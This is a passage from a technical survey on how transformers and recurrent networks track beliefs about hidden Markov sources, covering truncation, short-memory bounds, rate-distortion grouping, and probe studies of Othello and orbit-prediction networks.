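Longer training does not necessarily remove the remaining error. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 four-layer transformers on the original Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as the 2024 experiment. Both the excess prediction loss and the error of a linear probe for the exact beliefs fell smoothly, roughly as power laws. When one network's training continued to 100 million steps, its probe error stopped falling, rose, and then began to level off.

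Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was converging on an arrangement that it can express exactly and that is slightly displaced from the Bayesian one. It would pass near the exact beliefs on the way, so the error would dip before settling at the size of the displacement. This explanation fits the order of events, and Farrugia-Roberts predicted the levelling-off before it appeared. But the evidence comes from a single run, and the simplest version of the model does not match the curve's values. At errors this small, the result may also depend on the probe, since Emneby and colleagues' interventions on a Mess3 network showed that a probe can readily exploit directions the network does not use.

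### When old evidence counts the other way

For $x$ above 1/3, the eigenvalue $1-3x$ is negative, so the correction from a token changes sign with every step. At $x=0.5$, the source leaves its current state at every step. An A that has just arrived raises the probability of the state it favours from 0.333 to 0.6. An A from one step ago lowers that probability from 0.333 to 0.2, because the source has certainly left the state it was in. An A from two steps ago raises it from 0.333 to 0.4, because the source may have returned.

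A single head cannot produce this pattern, because its attention weights are never negative and all later positions receive the same value vector from a given token. If that vector points towards the A corner, the head can add more or less of it but cannot subtract it. Making the vector depend on the token's own position would not help, because the required sign depends on the distance between that token and the position attending to it.

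Two heads solve this problem. One head can attend at even distances with value vectors that point towards the corners, while the other attends at odd distances with vectors that point the opposite way. The difference between their contributions then follows the powers of the negative eigenvalue. Piotrowski and colleagues found this arrangement in their trained networks. At $x=0.5$, one-head transformers captured the belief geometry incompletely and predicted worse. A single layer with two heads reached a low KL divergence from the optimal forecasts at every parameter setting tested.

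### When single tokens carry no evidence

A sum of separate corrections suits Mess3 because each token is evidence on its own. This account must be changed for RRXOR, a source in which every third bit indicates whether the two random bits before it differ.

A single 0 from this source, with nothing else known, does not reveal the source's position in the three-step pattern, but it does mean that if the source has just emitted the first random bit, that bit was a 0. One step later, this information is no longer useful, because the calculation treats the newly arrived second random bit as unknown, which leaves the third bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every token except the newest therefore contributes a correction of exactly zero, so the formula ignores all earlier tokens.

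Trained networks do better than that, since Shai, Marzen and colleagues' transformer represented this source's exact beliefs across its layers. To recover those beliefs, a network must use combinations of tokens, such as whether two neighbouring bits match. One attention layer followed by a feedforward network could compute such a combination, and the next layer could then attend to the result. The formula has no such intermediate step. Piotrowski and colleagues restrict their claim to small transformers and to Mess3, where every sequence of letters is possible. In RRXOR, many sequences are impossible, and an observer often learns the position in the pattern by seeing a bit that could not occur if the pattern were at another position.

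### Sum or recursion in larger models

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a similar sum with a different method. They looked for the smallest transformer that could reliably predict a certain three-state hidden Markov model, and one layer with one head was enough. This transformer attended mostly to a few recent tokens. Its output weights were nearly identical to those of the best predictor that adds up one separate contribution from each of the last eight tokens.

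Here the contributions add up in the logits, the scores that a final exponential step turns into probabilities. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, which is how Bayes' rule combines independent pieces of evidence. Piotrowski and colleagues' corrections add up in the belief itself, before the feedforward network transforms it nonlinearly. In both cases, each token's contribution does not depend on what the other tokens are.

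Dai and colleagues then asked whether a pretrained language model works this way when it reads sequences from a hidden Markov model it has never seen. They compared several candidate algorithms inside the 28-layer model Qwen3-1.7B. One was a sum over the last four tokens, with weights learned from the sequence so far. Another was the spectral method, a true recursion that estimates the source's matrices from counts of single tokens, pairs and triples, then updates a belief one token at a time. For each candidate, they located the part of the activations that encodes its current state, replaced it with the state for a different sequence, and checked whether the model's forecast changed accordingly.

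Replacing the sum changed the forecasts clearly more than replacing the spectral state when the source changed slowly and its tokens were noisy, which is where belief tracking matters most. Both replacements had strong effects when the source changed quickly and its tokens were clear. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models use approximations over a limited window rather than optimal, iterative inference.

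The evidence against recursion does not fully support this conclusion. On the slow, noisy source, the spectral method matched the model's forecasts poorly at up to 4,096 tokens, so intervening on its state may have had little effect because its estimated matrices were inaccurate. Replacing the exact Bayesian belief also successfully moved the forecasts. The sum and the exact belief are strongly related on such data, so an intervention on one will partly change the other. The experiment still makes it unlikely that the model runs this particular recursion.

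### How much depth does a source need?

One layer can be enough when old evidence matters less over time. In 2024, *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* tested how the required depth changes when old evidence stays relevant. Each network learned one fixed source from five million sequences of 120 tokens. The transformers had one to seven layers, and the recurrent network had one. A transformer counted as fitting a given length if its error at that length fell below a threshold of 0.05 or 0.1. The error for probabilities was the total variation distance from the true distribution.

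The sources without fading evidence were versions of a cyclic source. Its hidden state is one of several places. Each token specifies a route that visits all of them, and the state moves one place along that route. A single token usually gives little information about the present state when the others are unknown, but the whole sequence determines it. A sum of separate corrections therefore fails on this source for much the same reason as it does on RRXOR.

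| Source | Target during training | Depth that transformers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random hidden Markov model | true belief at each step | constant |
| Linear system with random noise | next observation | constant |
| Cyclic sources and products of random matrices | true belief or state at each step | about the logarithm of the length |
| Cyclic source that rarely reveals its state | next token | no success with up to seven layers |

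The logarithm comes from computing the exact product in parallel. The first layer multiplies the matrices of neighbouring tokens in pairs, the second multiplies pairs of pairs, and so on. After $L$ layers, each position can hold the product for its last $2^L$ tokens, so seven layers cover 128. In most of the structured tasks, the sequence length that transformers could fit grew at least this fast with depth. A seven-layer transformer trained on matrix products fell short, which the researchers attribute to slow training.

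They also proved that such networks exist. If the source's transitions are deterministic, $\lceil\log_2 T\rceil$ layers with two heads each can track the belief over $T$ tokens, and the number of bits per activation has to grow only with the logarithm of $T$. If the transitions are random, the doubling scheme is much less practical than its layer count suggests. The entries of the product shrink exponentially with its length, and the proof then requires a number of bits proportional to $T$, as well as extra feedforward layers to rescale the result so that it sums to one. It also excludes sources in which some transition or emission has probability zero.

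The training targets matter as much as the depth. The logarithmic pattern appeared when the researchers supplied the correct belief or state at every position, which nobody can do for a language model. In the hardest task, the network had only the tokens to learn from. A cyclic source ran unobserved for a random time, then emitted a signal, and the next token revealed its state. No transformer learned to predict that token, even for short sequences. Seven layers are enough to combine 128 updates, so insufficient depth cannot explain the failure. The researchers attribute it to a long dependency combined with rare feedback, since most training tokens gave no hint about the hidden state. The one-layer recurrent network learned this task and all the others at the full length of 120.

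### Writing the belief down

Writing out intermediate steps can restore the missing recursion. If a transformer outputs its current belief and then receives it as input, the next calculation starts from a finished summary at the bottom layer. Doing this after every token is slow, so *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* used block chain of thought, which does it once every $b$ tokens. The network then needs only enough layers to cover one block. With blocks of eight tokens, a three-layer transformer on the cyclic source and a four-layer one on matrix products both handled sequences of 60 tokens, much longer than they could handle without the method. The drawback is training time, which grows with the cube of the sequence length divided by $b$, compared with the square of the length in ordinary training.

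Here too, the network learned to write down correct beliefs because its training targets included them. On the source that rarely reveals its state, the network had nothing useful to write down, and the researchers did not expect the method to help.

Recurrent networks outperformed transformers on every task in the 2024 results, but LSTMs did worse than transformers in Agarwal and colleagues' later filtering task, where the matrices change with every sequence. The tuned transformer for this task had nine layers, and the doubling scheme needs only six to combine 50 observations. Yet its error grew sharply between 20 observations, the length of its training sequences, and 50. Its position embeddings are a more likely cause than too little depth. The network learned a separate embedding for each position, and training on short sequences never adjusted the embeddings for later positions.

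## What is lost when old input is dropped?

If attention fades as fast as it did in the one-layer Mess3 networks, a token twelve steps old has less than a thousandth of the newest token's weight. Ignoring such tokens altogether would hardly change the forecasts. Truncation does exactly that: the predictor uses only the most recent $M$ tokens. The best it can do is start from the stationary belief $\pi$ at the edge of the window and apply the exact update from there,

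$$\hat\eta_t=\frac{\pi\,T^{(z_{t-M+1})}\cdots T^{(z_t)}}{\pi\,T^{(z_{t-M+1})}\cdots T^{(z_t)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

If a network keeps only the last $M$ tokens, it forms the same belief for all histories that end in the same $M$ tokens, which is a crude way of merging them. The resulting error depends on how much the earlier tokens would have changed that belief.

### When the starting point stops mattering

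Suppose two trackers follow the alarm source and see the same tokens, but one starts out certain of the low-alarm regime and the other of the high-alarm regime.

| Tokens seen | Belief in the high regime, after starting at 0 | Belief in the high regime, after starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| one alarm | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| two alarms | 0.615 | 0.784 |
| three alarms | 0.761 | 0.782 |
| four alarms | 0.780 | 0.782 |

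Mixed evidence brings the two beliefs together more slowly. After alarm, quiet, alarm, quiet, they are 0.295 and 0.328. Engineers call a belief tracker a filter and this convergence filter stability. A truncated tracker is one that started from the wrong belief $M$ tokens ago, so if the filter is stable, lengthening the window shrinks the error toward zero.

Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026), in *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, bound the rate. For a hidden Markov model in which every state can emit every token, the average total variation distance between the full and the truncated forecast is at most $\alpha^M$, with

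$$\alpha=(1-\delta_T)(2-\delta_E).$$

Here $\delta_T$ is the probability shared by the next-state distributions of the two most dissimilar states, and $\delta_E$ is the same overlap for their token distributions. In Mess3 with the parameters of the worked example ($x=0.15$, with each state emitting its own letter 60% of the time), $\delta_T=0.45$ and $\delta_E=0.6$. Then $\alpha=0.77$, and 18 tokens are enough to guarantee an average error below 0.01.

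The bound is often too pessimistic to be useful. For the alarm source, the overlaps are 0.4 and 0.2, which gives $\alpha=1.08$ and no guarantee, even though the table shows that the source's old evidence quickly stops mattering. Akman and colleagues also prove a weaker result that covers this source. If every state can emit every token and the states' distributions over blocks of tokens are linearly independent, the error goes to zero as the window grows, but they don't state how fast.

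Hao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Multi-task Learners*, do derive a rate from such a condition, requiring that any two beliefs that differ by some amount lead to token distributions that differ by at least a fraction $\gamma$ of that amount. The window needed for an average error $\epsilon$ then grows as $\gamma^{-4}\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the rank of the transition matrix. Halving $\gamma$, which makes the tokens less informative, multiplies the window by 16. In a 16-layer transformer they trained on a mixture of hidden Markov models, probes recovered recent tokens from the activations more accurately than distant ones, which is compatible with a window but does not establish one.

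*Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (Kim, 2026) shows that in some systems a window of observations does not determine the belief unless the agent also keeps its own recent actions. If the window includes both, and the influence of the initial belief decays exponentially, the error in the belief shrinks exponentially with the window's length, and the resulting error in estimated cost shrinks with it. Kim averages over the histories that a given policy produces, because a guarantee for every possible history would require accuracy on sequences that almost never occur.

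### The short-memory theorem

Even without filter stability, a short window can be enough if recent tokens supply the same information as the dropped ones. For example, a source might cycle forever through a fixed list of 1,024 random binary digits. Its position changes predictably, so information from the distant past always stays relevant. But 24 consecutive digits will usually occur at only one place in the list, so a window of that length is usually enough to identify the current position.

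*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves a theorem that covers both cases. Let $I$ be the mutual information between a source's past and its future, which is the average amount by which knowing the past reduces uncertainty about the entire future. The best predictor that uses only the last $L$ tokens has an average KL divergence of at most $I/L$ from the predictor that is given the source's distribution and the entire past.

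The proof is short when the source's statistics do not change over time. Let $e_k$ be the average extra log loss of the best predictor that sees only the last $k$ tokens. Imagine switching on a predictor in the middle of a sequence. Its first forecast costs $e_0$ more than a forecast from the full past, its second costs $e_1$ more, and so on. By the chain rule for information, these extra losses add up to $I$. They also never increase, since the best predictor cannot get worse with more context. Therefore

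$$L\,e_L\le e_0+e_1+\dots+e_{L-1}\le I.$$

When a forecast goes wrong because old information is missing, the next token is surprising, and that surprise reveals some of what was lost.

In a hidden Markov model, the past affects the future only through the current hidden state, so the mutual information $I$ between past and future is at most $\log n$ for a model with $n$ states. For 64 states that is 4.16 nats, and a window of about 416 tokens is enough to keep the average KL divergence to 0.01 nats, however slowly the source changes.

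Many sources can be predicted well with a much shorter window than the theorem requires. For the alarm source, the theorem guarantees a loss within 0.01 nats of the optimum with a window of 70 tokens, but a predictor that sees only the latest token is within about 0.005 nats. In the worst case, the theorem cannot be improved by more than a constant factor, because Sharan and colleagues construct hidden Markov models that need a window proportional to $\log n$ divided by the target error.

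### Large errors behind a small average

The guarantee applies to an average over tokens, so the errors can be concentrated on a few histories. This is easy to calculate for the Even Process, a two-state source used as an example in *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2019). The process emits an even number of 1s between consecutive 0s. If the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and if it is odd, the next symbol must be 1.

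Truncation doesn't affect the forecast if the window contains a 0, because we can then tell whether the current run of 1s began an even or odd number of steps ago. We can't tell this from a window of only 1s. If such a window has even length, the best forecast from it is a 2/3 probability of another 1, but the correct probability is either 1/2 or 1.

| Window | Share of positions where it holds only 1s | Average extra loss at those positions, nats | Average extra loss overall, nats |
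|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 25% | 0.174 | 0.044 |
| 10 tokens | 3.1% | 0.174 | 0.0055 |
| 20 tokens | 0.1% | 0.174 | 0.00017 |

A longer window makes the bad histories rarer but doesn't improve the forecasts on them. Two trackers that start in opposite states also stay apart for as long as the run of 1s lasts, so the filter is not stable on these histories.

Suppose one in every hundred tokens of a text depends on a fair coin flip recorded before the window begins. A truncated predictor has to guess at each of those tokens, which adds 0.69 nats of loss each time. Its average extra loss is only 0.007 nats per token, which would meet the target of 0.01. Sharan and colleagues read their theorem as partly a negative result about average prediction error, because a model can lower that average a lot by correctly guessing words like "a" and "the". They suggest scoring models at selected positions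 instead, much as a question-answering test does. A low average next-token loss is therefore weak evidence that a language model keeps track of distant facts.

### Random state machines

In 2019 Marzen and Crutchfield tested how close networks come to optimal prediction, using 1,755 random state machines with up to four states and binary output. In these machines, the current state and the emitted token together determine the next state, so the best achievable accuracy can be calculated exactly. They compared three types of predictor, each trained on 2,500 tokens and tested on the next 2,500. Logistic regression used only a window of up to ten tokens. LSTMs and reservoir computers are both recurrent, but a reservoir computer's recurrent weights are random and fixed, so only its output layer learns.

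| Predictor | Average shortfall from the best accuracy | Worst machine, with the best size of predictor |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| Reservoir computer | 4.0% | 9.7% |
| Logistic regression on a window | 6.5% | 27.3% |

Some badly sized predictors fell short of the optimum by as much as 50%. The window clearly hurt prediction on certain machines, but it cannot explain the LSTMs' errors. A single recurrent unit with the update $h_{t+1}=x_t(1-h_t)$ tracks the Even Process exactly, yet the trained LSTMs were still slightly below the optimum on it. They were trained on 2,500 tokens, so too little data is a plausible cause, although Marzen and Crutchfield point out that a Bayesian method for inferring the machine itself had succeeded with far less.

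The larger benchmark, which Marzen and colleagues published in 2023, used random machines built from 30, 300 or 3,000 candidate states, about 80% of which remained in use. They calculated $h(m)$, the average uncertainty about the next token given the last $m$ tokens. For large machines, $h(m)$ was still about 0.7 nats after 15 tokens, compared with about 0.5 nats given the entire past. A fair coin has an uncertainty of 0.693 nats, so 15 tokens of context had given almost none of the possible reduction in uncertainty.

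Fano's inequality turns this uncertainty into a minimum error rate. For binary tokens, a predictor that sees $m$ tokens and picks the wrong one with probability $P_e$ must satisfy

$$-P_e\ln P_e-(1-P_e)\ln(1-P_e)\ge h(m).$$

The lowest possible error rate on these machines is about 25%, and blind guessing gives 50%. The inequality implies that predictors with reasonably long windows have an error rate of at least about 40%, which is 60% above the minimum. Trained LSTMs did a little better, with an error rate roughly 50% above the minimum.

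These figures are sometimes a poor guide to later models because the windows were short. The short-memory theorem limits the shortfall for a machine with 2,400 states to $7.8/L$ nats. That limit is too loose to be useful at 15 tokens, but at 778 tokens it is 0.01 nats. A language model with a context of many thousands of tokens has all the input it needs for such a source, and its difficulty would be learning how to use that input. The LSTMs had no fixed window. They had 110 units for machines with about 240 states, so they may have had too few units to represent the belief, or training may have failed to find the right update.

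For some sources, $I$ is infinite, so no window length comes with a guarantee. Marzen and colleagues give the example of events with occasional extremely long waits between them, where a good forecast depends on the time since the last event. The minimum error rate is 0.0001 with the full past and at least 0.02 with only the last five tokens.

### Learning from a window

Even with a long enough window, a predictor may be unable to learn what follows each possible sequence of tokens in it. With two kinds of token and 416 positions, there are about $10^{125}$ different windows. Sharan and colleagues show that simple counting works, but only on sequences whose length is exponential in the window length. They also show that, for some sources with large vocabularies, every efficient algorithm needs exponentially long sequences, assuming that certain constraint problems are as hard as researchers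 conjecture.

For small sources, using the whole history requires much less data than using only a window of recent tokens. Han, Jiang and Wu (2024), in *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory*, study a predictor that learns an unknown hidden Markov model from a single sequence of $N$ tokens. If the numbers of states and symbols are fixed, the best achievable KL divergence is of order $\log N/N$. The best earlier guarantee, which relied on a window, was of order $1/\log N$. For a million tokens, leaving out constants, the first rate is 0.000014 and the second is 0.07. The better algorithm averages over sequences of hidden states, and its running time grows so steeply with the size of the source that for large sources Han and colleagues use a window of about $\log N$ tokens.

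The transformer that Akman and colleagues construct has the same problem with size. Its first $M$ layers each copy one token to the final position, and a last layer looks up the forecast for that window in a table. For the Mess3 example with an 18-token window, the table would need about 387 million entries. The construction proves that a transformer can do truncated belief tracking, but a network trained by gradient descent would need a more compact method, such as summing separate corrections.

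### What transformers have been found to do

Nobody appears to have rerun the 2019 or 2023 benchmark on transformers or state-space models. The closest later test is *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024), which trained recurrent networks and transformers on samples from random probabilistic automata. The number of states, the rank of the emission matrix and the entropy all affected how well the networks learned, and recurrent networks did better than transformers. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) found that transformers did better on some regular languages when the models had to infer each new language from examples in the context. Neither experiment separates errors caused by dropped input from other errors.

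Agarwal and colleagues showed with a tuned filtering network that transformers do not have to truncate, at least within the network's training length. The clearest evidence of truncation in pretrained models is the four-token sum that Dai and colleagues tested in Qwen3-1.7B. In their slow, noisy source, evidence four steps old keeps about two thirds of its original weight ($0.9^4$), so a four-token window discards a good deal of useful evidence. They acknowledge that combining older evidence would lower the loss in such cases.

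The loss may often be small, since the forecasts of the 12 open models tested generally approached the optimum as the context grew. A short window may also make sense for a model that has to learn the source from its prompt. With four kinds of token, a full table for four-token windows has 256 rows, which a prompt of 4,096 tokens can fill reasonably well. A table for eight-token windows has 65,536 rows, too many for that prompt to fill. But a model that adds up separate contributions needs far fewer weights than a table does, so a shortage of data is a weaker explanation for why it would stop after four tokens.

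## Which histories do networks treat as the same?

Coarse-graining means giving several histories the same internal state. It is lossless when the merged histories belong to the same causal state and lossy when they imply different futures. Truncation merges histories that share their most recent tokens, even if they imply different futures. A network could be more selective about which histories it merges.

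Lossy merging has a minimum cost. Suppose two histories have the true next-token distributions $p$ and $p'$, and the network makes the same prediction $q$ from their shared state. By the triangle inequality, the total variation distances satisfy

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)+\mathrm{TV}(p',q)\ \ge\ \mathrm{TV}(p,p').$$

The larger of the two errors must therefore be at least half the distance between the true predictions. This holds for any later computation that uses only the shared state. The same argument applies to longer futures, with $p$ and $p'$ as distributions over whole continuations.

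In the alarm example, the true probability of another alarm is 0.375 after "alarm, quiet" and 0.625 after "quiet, alarm". A predictor that merges the two histories must be wrong by at least 0.125 on one of them. The histories are equally common, so the shared forecast with the lowest log loss is 0.5, which gives an average loss 0.032 nats higher than forecasting the true probabilities. If the first history were nine times as common as the second, the best shared forecast would be 0.4, with an error of 0.025 on the common history and 0.225 on the rare one.

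Feng and Meng separate this cost from ordinary prediction error. Let $\Pi$ be the true forecast after a history, $Z$ the state the machine keeps, and $\bar\Pi$ the average of the true forecasts over all histories that share the state. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\Pi\,\|\,q(Z))=\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\Pi\,\|\,\bar\Pi)+\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\Pi\,\|\,q(Z)).$$

Better training of the output layer can remove the second term, but only a finer grouping can reduce the first. When the second term is zero, the predictor forecasts the average for each group, which can be well calibrated even though it is wrong for individual histories.

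### Harmless now, costly later

Treating two histories as the same can make predictions worse only at later tokens, as happened with the source that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. This delayed effect is easy to calculate for one of the sources in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). A marker starts at the left end of a line with five positions. Each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it in place, and all the moves that keep it on the line are equally likely.

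After "right, stay" the marker is at position 2, and after "right, right" it is at position 3. All three moves have probability 1/3 at both positions, so merging the two histories doesn't affect the next forecast. If the next token is "left", the first history puts the marker at position 1, where "left" is impossible and the other two moves have probability 1/2 each. The second puts it at position 2, where all three moves still have probability 1/3. The total variation distance between these forecasts is 1/3, so a predictor that still gives both histories the same forecast has an error of at least 1/6 on one of them.

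A recurrent network that has merged the two histories cannot distinguish them at this point, but a transformer can still compute the position from the earlier tokens.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) discourages such mergers by training a transformer to predict its own next hidden state. If a hidden state gives the correct next-token forecast, and together with the next token determines the next hidden state, it contains everything needed to forecast all future tokens. Under these conditions, positions 2 and 3 on the line could no longer share a hidden state, because "left" leads from them to positions with different next-token forecasts.

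### The best grouping for a given memory

With limited memory, some lossy mergers are unavoidable, and predictive rate-distortion theory asks which ones cost least. It measures the cost of a grouping by how much information about the future it loses,

$$d=I(\text{past};\text{future})-I(\text{state};\text{future}).$$

The rate is the amount of information the state keeps about the past. Each rate has a lowest achievable loss, and *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (2014) describes the resulting curve as the boundary between achievable and unachievable predictors. Causal states lie at the end of the curve where $d$ is zero. *Structure or Noise?* (2007) starts from causal states and lowers the rate to get simpler models, which may assign a history to a state at random.

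The exact optimum is usually hard to compute. Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, instead bound the number of groups needed by comparing two simple schemes. The first merges histories with the same last $L$ tokens. The second merges histories whose beliefs fall in the same small cell of the belief space. Nearby beliefs imply similar futures, so the information lost shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the cells. For a source with uncountably many causal states, the number of groups needed grows no faster than

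$$\left(\frac{1}{d}\right)^{\min(h_0/\lambda,\;D)}.$$

The number of possible sequences grows with length at the rate $h_0$, the loss from using a window falls at the rate $\lambda$, and $D$ is the fractal dimension of the set of beliefs. $D$ is at most the number of hidden states, but the exponent for windows has no upper bound because $\lambda$ can be arbitrarily small.

Windows of recent tokens are a wasteful way to track the Even Process, in which 1s come in even-length runs between 0s. Two states are enough to predict it exactly once a 0 has appeared, but a ten-token window distinguishes 232 strings and still fails on long runs of 1s. Windows work much better for the alarm source, because grouping histories by their recent tokens also groups them by belief.

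The amount of data limits how fine a grouping is worth learning. With $T$ tokens, Marzen and Crutchfield estimate the loss only to within about $1/\sqrt{T}$, so smaller differences between groupings can't be detected. For a source with $D=1.8$, a million tokens could justify at most about 250,000 groups, ignoring constant factors.

This theory assumes that the whole past is available when a history is assigned to a group. A recurrent network has to compute each new group from the previous one, which can take far more memory. Feng and Meng give the example of counting the 1s among the last $n$ bits from a source where each bit is a noisy copy of the one $n$ steps earlier. For $n=1{,}000$, the count fits in ten bits. Keeping it up to date to within a fixed error takes memory proportional to $n$, because updating it requires some information about each bit as it leaves the window.

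### Testing the grouping in Othello networks

Neither theory determines which histories a trained network treats as the same. Vafa and colleagues test this with an inductive bias probe, which examines how a network generalises from a small amount of new data. They assign a random label, 0 or 1, to each true state, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled histories, and record its predictions on other histories. They repeat this for 100 random labellings.

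The probe gives two scores. If $\phi(x)$ is the true state after history $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ is the prediction after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, they are

$$\text{R-IB}=\Pr[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')],$$
$$\text{D-IB}=1-\Pr[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\ne\phi(x')].$$

R-IB is high if the network treats histories with the same state alike, and D-IB is high if it distinguishes histories with different states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

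The main test uses Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they trap. Each token names the square just played, and different move orders can lead to the same board. After training on 20 million games, all five types of network had a legal move as their top prediction at least 99% of the time, but their probe scores were much weaker. The last two columns below split D-IB by whether the two boards allow the same legal moves.

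| Pretrained network | R-IB | D-IB, all pairs | D-IB, same legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.632 | 0.797 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.563 | 0.610 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.703 | 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.682 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.653 | 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Every network was worse at telling two boards apart when both allowed the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks tend to group boards by which moves can come next. When they fine-tuned networks to output the board, the predicted board was often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

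These scores show the tendency, but it explains little of the overall failure. For every network, D-IB over all pairs is almost identical to D-IB over pairs with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves must have been rare in the test. Without those pairs, the transformer would still score only 0.625.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of shared legal moves from that of general similarity. On the five-position line, where Vafa and colleagues found the same tendency, positions are on average 1.3 steps apart if they have the same legal moves and 2.3 if they don't. A network that simply generalised to nearby positions would therefore produce a gap in the same direction. Boards with the same legal moves may likewise have more discs in common. Random labels make this problem worse because two boards that differ by one disc can get opposite labels, and even a network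 that represented every square perfectly might predict similar labels for them.

The scores also depend on the amount of new data. With 500 labelled examples instead of 100, the transformer's D-IB rose to 0.853 and its R-IB fell to 0.578. All the test histories were reorderings of a single ten-move opening, so they are weak evidence of how the networks group boards later in the game.

### Do better scores mean better transfer?

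Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three new tasks that depend only on the board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edges. They report that networks with better probe scores did better on these tasks. They combine the two probe scores into one, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), which rises when either improves. Its correlations with accuracy on the three tasks are 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, reported without their signs.

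Calculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks, five pretrained and five untrained, gives these sizes to within rounding, but all three are negative, so networks with higher summary scores tended to be less accurate. An untrained recurrent network with a summary score of about 23 strongly affects the result, but the correlations are also negative among the five pretrained networks, at about −0.6 to −0.7. The published results therefore contradict the claim that a better probe score predicts better transfer.

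Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% on the first task, from 85.5% to 96.5% on the second, and from 96.7% to 99.6% on the third. Yet the pretrained transformer's R-IB was almost the same as an untrained transformer's (0.703 against 0.708), and its D-IB was lower (0.624 against 0.843). Learning to predict moves helped the network answer questions about the board in a way that these probe scores did not reflect.

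### Boards that can be read and edited

Earlier experiments suggested that Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves, represents the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that probes recovered the board from the activations, although the network had never received the rules or seen a board. The first successful probes were nonlinear, so the probes themselves might have been working out the board. Later work found that a linear probe is enough if it labels discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

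*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) checks how much of this success requires the network. A simple predictor that knows who placed each disc but ignores all flips gets about 80% of squares right. A linear probe for black and white gets only 74%, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes flips. With the labels "mine" and "theirs", a linear probe reaches 98.6%, against 81% for the simple predictor. This closes 92% of the gap between the predictor and perfect accuracy, which is strong evidence that the activations contain the effects of flips. The probe still gets nearly one square per board wrong on average.

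Even if a probe can read the board from the network's activations, the network may not use it to make predictions. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example from a different model, which solves Sudoku and maze problems. Linear probes could read many features of the problem from that model's activations, but removing the directions those probes used had about as much effect as removing random directions.

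When researchers changed Othello-GPT's activations to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats this as evidence that the represented board has a causal role in predicting the next move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its representation of the board, then using it to find the legal moves.

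These findings are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues. The editing experiments test whether a network uses the board to predict the next move, while the inductive bias probe tests whether it relies on the board when it learns a new task. A network can compute the board in its middle layers and keep mainly the legal moves in its final ones. This fits with Garg's best probe for "mine" and "theirs", which read the activations after the sixth of eight layers. Training on a new task from the final layer might then start from a representation in which different boards are already partly merged.

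This explanation remains untested, and the two sets of results come from different networks. A direct test would apply both methods to the same network, layer by layer, using pairs of boards that are equally similar but differ in whether they allow the same moves. The existing evidence suggests that the networks tend to merge boards on new tasks, but it doesn't show that they lack a representation of the board.

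### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then tested whether it generalised from masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities that govern the motion in Newtonian mechanics. After they fine-tuned it on small datasets built from these quantities, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

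They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of gravity on a planet, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of predictions. The correct law is $F\propto m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the star and $r$ is the distance between them.

| Sample | Formula fitted to the predicted force |
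|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

A simple predictor given the true state produced the correct law every time, so the task was feasible. But the five formulas are weak evidence that the network applies five different laws, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and a formula search returns its best candidate even when nothing fits well. The simulated planets have at most 0.001 solar masses, so in those units the second formula is nearly constant. The table is stronger evidence that the network predicted forces poorly than of how it made those predictions.

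Some of the merging may also have been harmless for the original task. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so a light planet and a heavy one can follow the same path and produce the same tokens. A perfect orbit predictor can put both in one causal state, although the forces on them differ. Vafa and colleagues partly allow for this by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the fitted formula was still wrong, with force proportional to $m_1/e^r$.

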